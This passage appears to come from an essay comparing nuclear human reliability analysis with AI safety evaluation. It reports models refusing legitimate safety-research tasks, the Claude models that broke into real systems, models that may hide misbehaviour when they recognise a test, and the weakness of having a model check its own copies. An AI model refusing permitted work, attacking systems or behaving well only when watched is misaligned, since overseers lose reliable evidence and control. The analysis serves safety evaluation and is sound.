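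In one kind of safety case, the developer argues that a model is incapable of causing the harm. AISI published a template in 2024 for this argument about offensive cyber capabilities. After the Zero Energy results, the argument would be hard to make for the newest OpenAI models, so a developer would have to argue that the model will not attack or that something will stop the attack. A claim that the model will not attack depends directly on its failure rate in situations the tests may not cover.

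### Where the comparison with operators breaks down

HRA treats different crews as at least partly independent. One crew may be slow to declare an ELAP while another declares it immediately, and an HEP averages over them. Copies of an AI model have the same training and therefore the same faults. If 1,000 crews each have a 1% chance of failing, about ten will probably fail. If there is a 1% chance that a model contains a fault that makes every copy fail in a certain situation, the expected number of failures among 1,000 copies is also ten, but in that situation either all of them will fail or none will.

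Shared faults also weaken checks. If one crew member makes an error 1% of the time and an independent checker misses 1% of errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 attempts. If the checker is a copy of the model that made the error, it might miss every error caused by a shared fault, and errors could get through as often as once in 100 attempts. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts raises this concern. The review found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, so it could have missed about half of the similar incidents.

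Models may also recognise that they are in a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its September simulation, and OpenAI mentions it as a limitation of its alignment tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 5% of all other runs, whether in tests or actual use. The measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in actual use.

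Tests could also overestimate the probability of failure, because a model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely. The Claude models that broke into real systems had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. For common tasks, AI evaluators can compare tests with records of actual use, as French researchers did with nuclear simulators, but there are no such records for a catastrophic failure that has never happened.

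Clean results can also be weaker evidence than they seem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to work on safety-related research. A refusal reveals little about what the model would have done had it accepted. If a model refused 100 out of 300 tasks, only 200 clean runs would count, and the upper bound on the sabotage rate among accepted tasks would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

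AI evaluators have one large advantage over HRA analysts, which is that they can change a single performance-influencing factor and keep the rest the same, as AISI did when it rewrote the instructions. Running the same task with and without internet access, or with and without a person answering the model's questions, would show how much each condition matters. Four conditions with two states each give 16 combinations, and running each combination 300 times would take 4,800 runs and cost about $800,000 at Zero Energy prices.

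The results would still apply only to that model and that task. HRA analysts can borrow error rates from maintenance, aviation or laboratory experiments because people do the work in all of them. AI evaluators have no established equivalent of THERP's tables or the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA, and it is unclear how long one would stay useful. AISI found that information from earlier incidents helped it test for related failures in new models. It calls the problem of finding failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".
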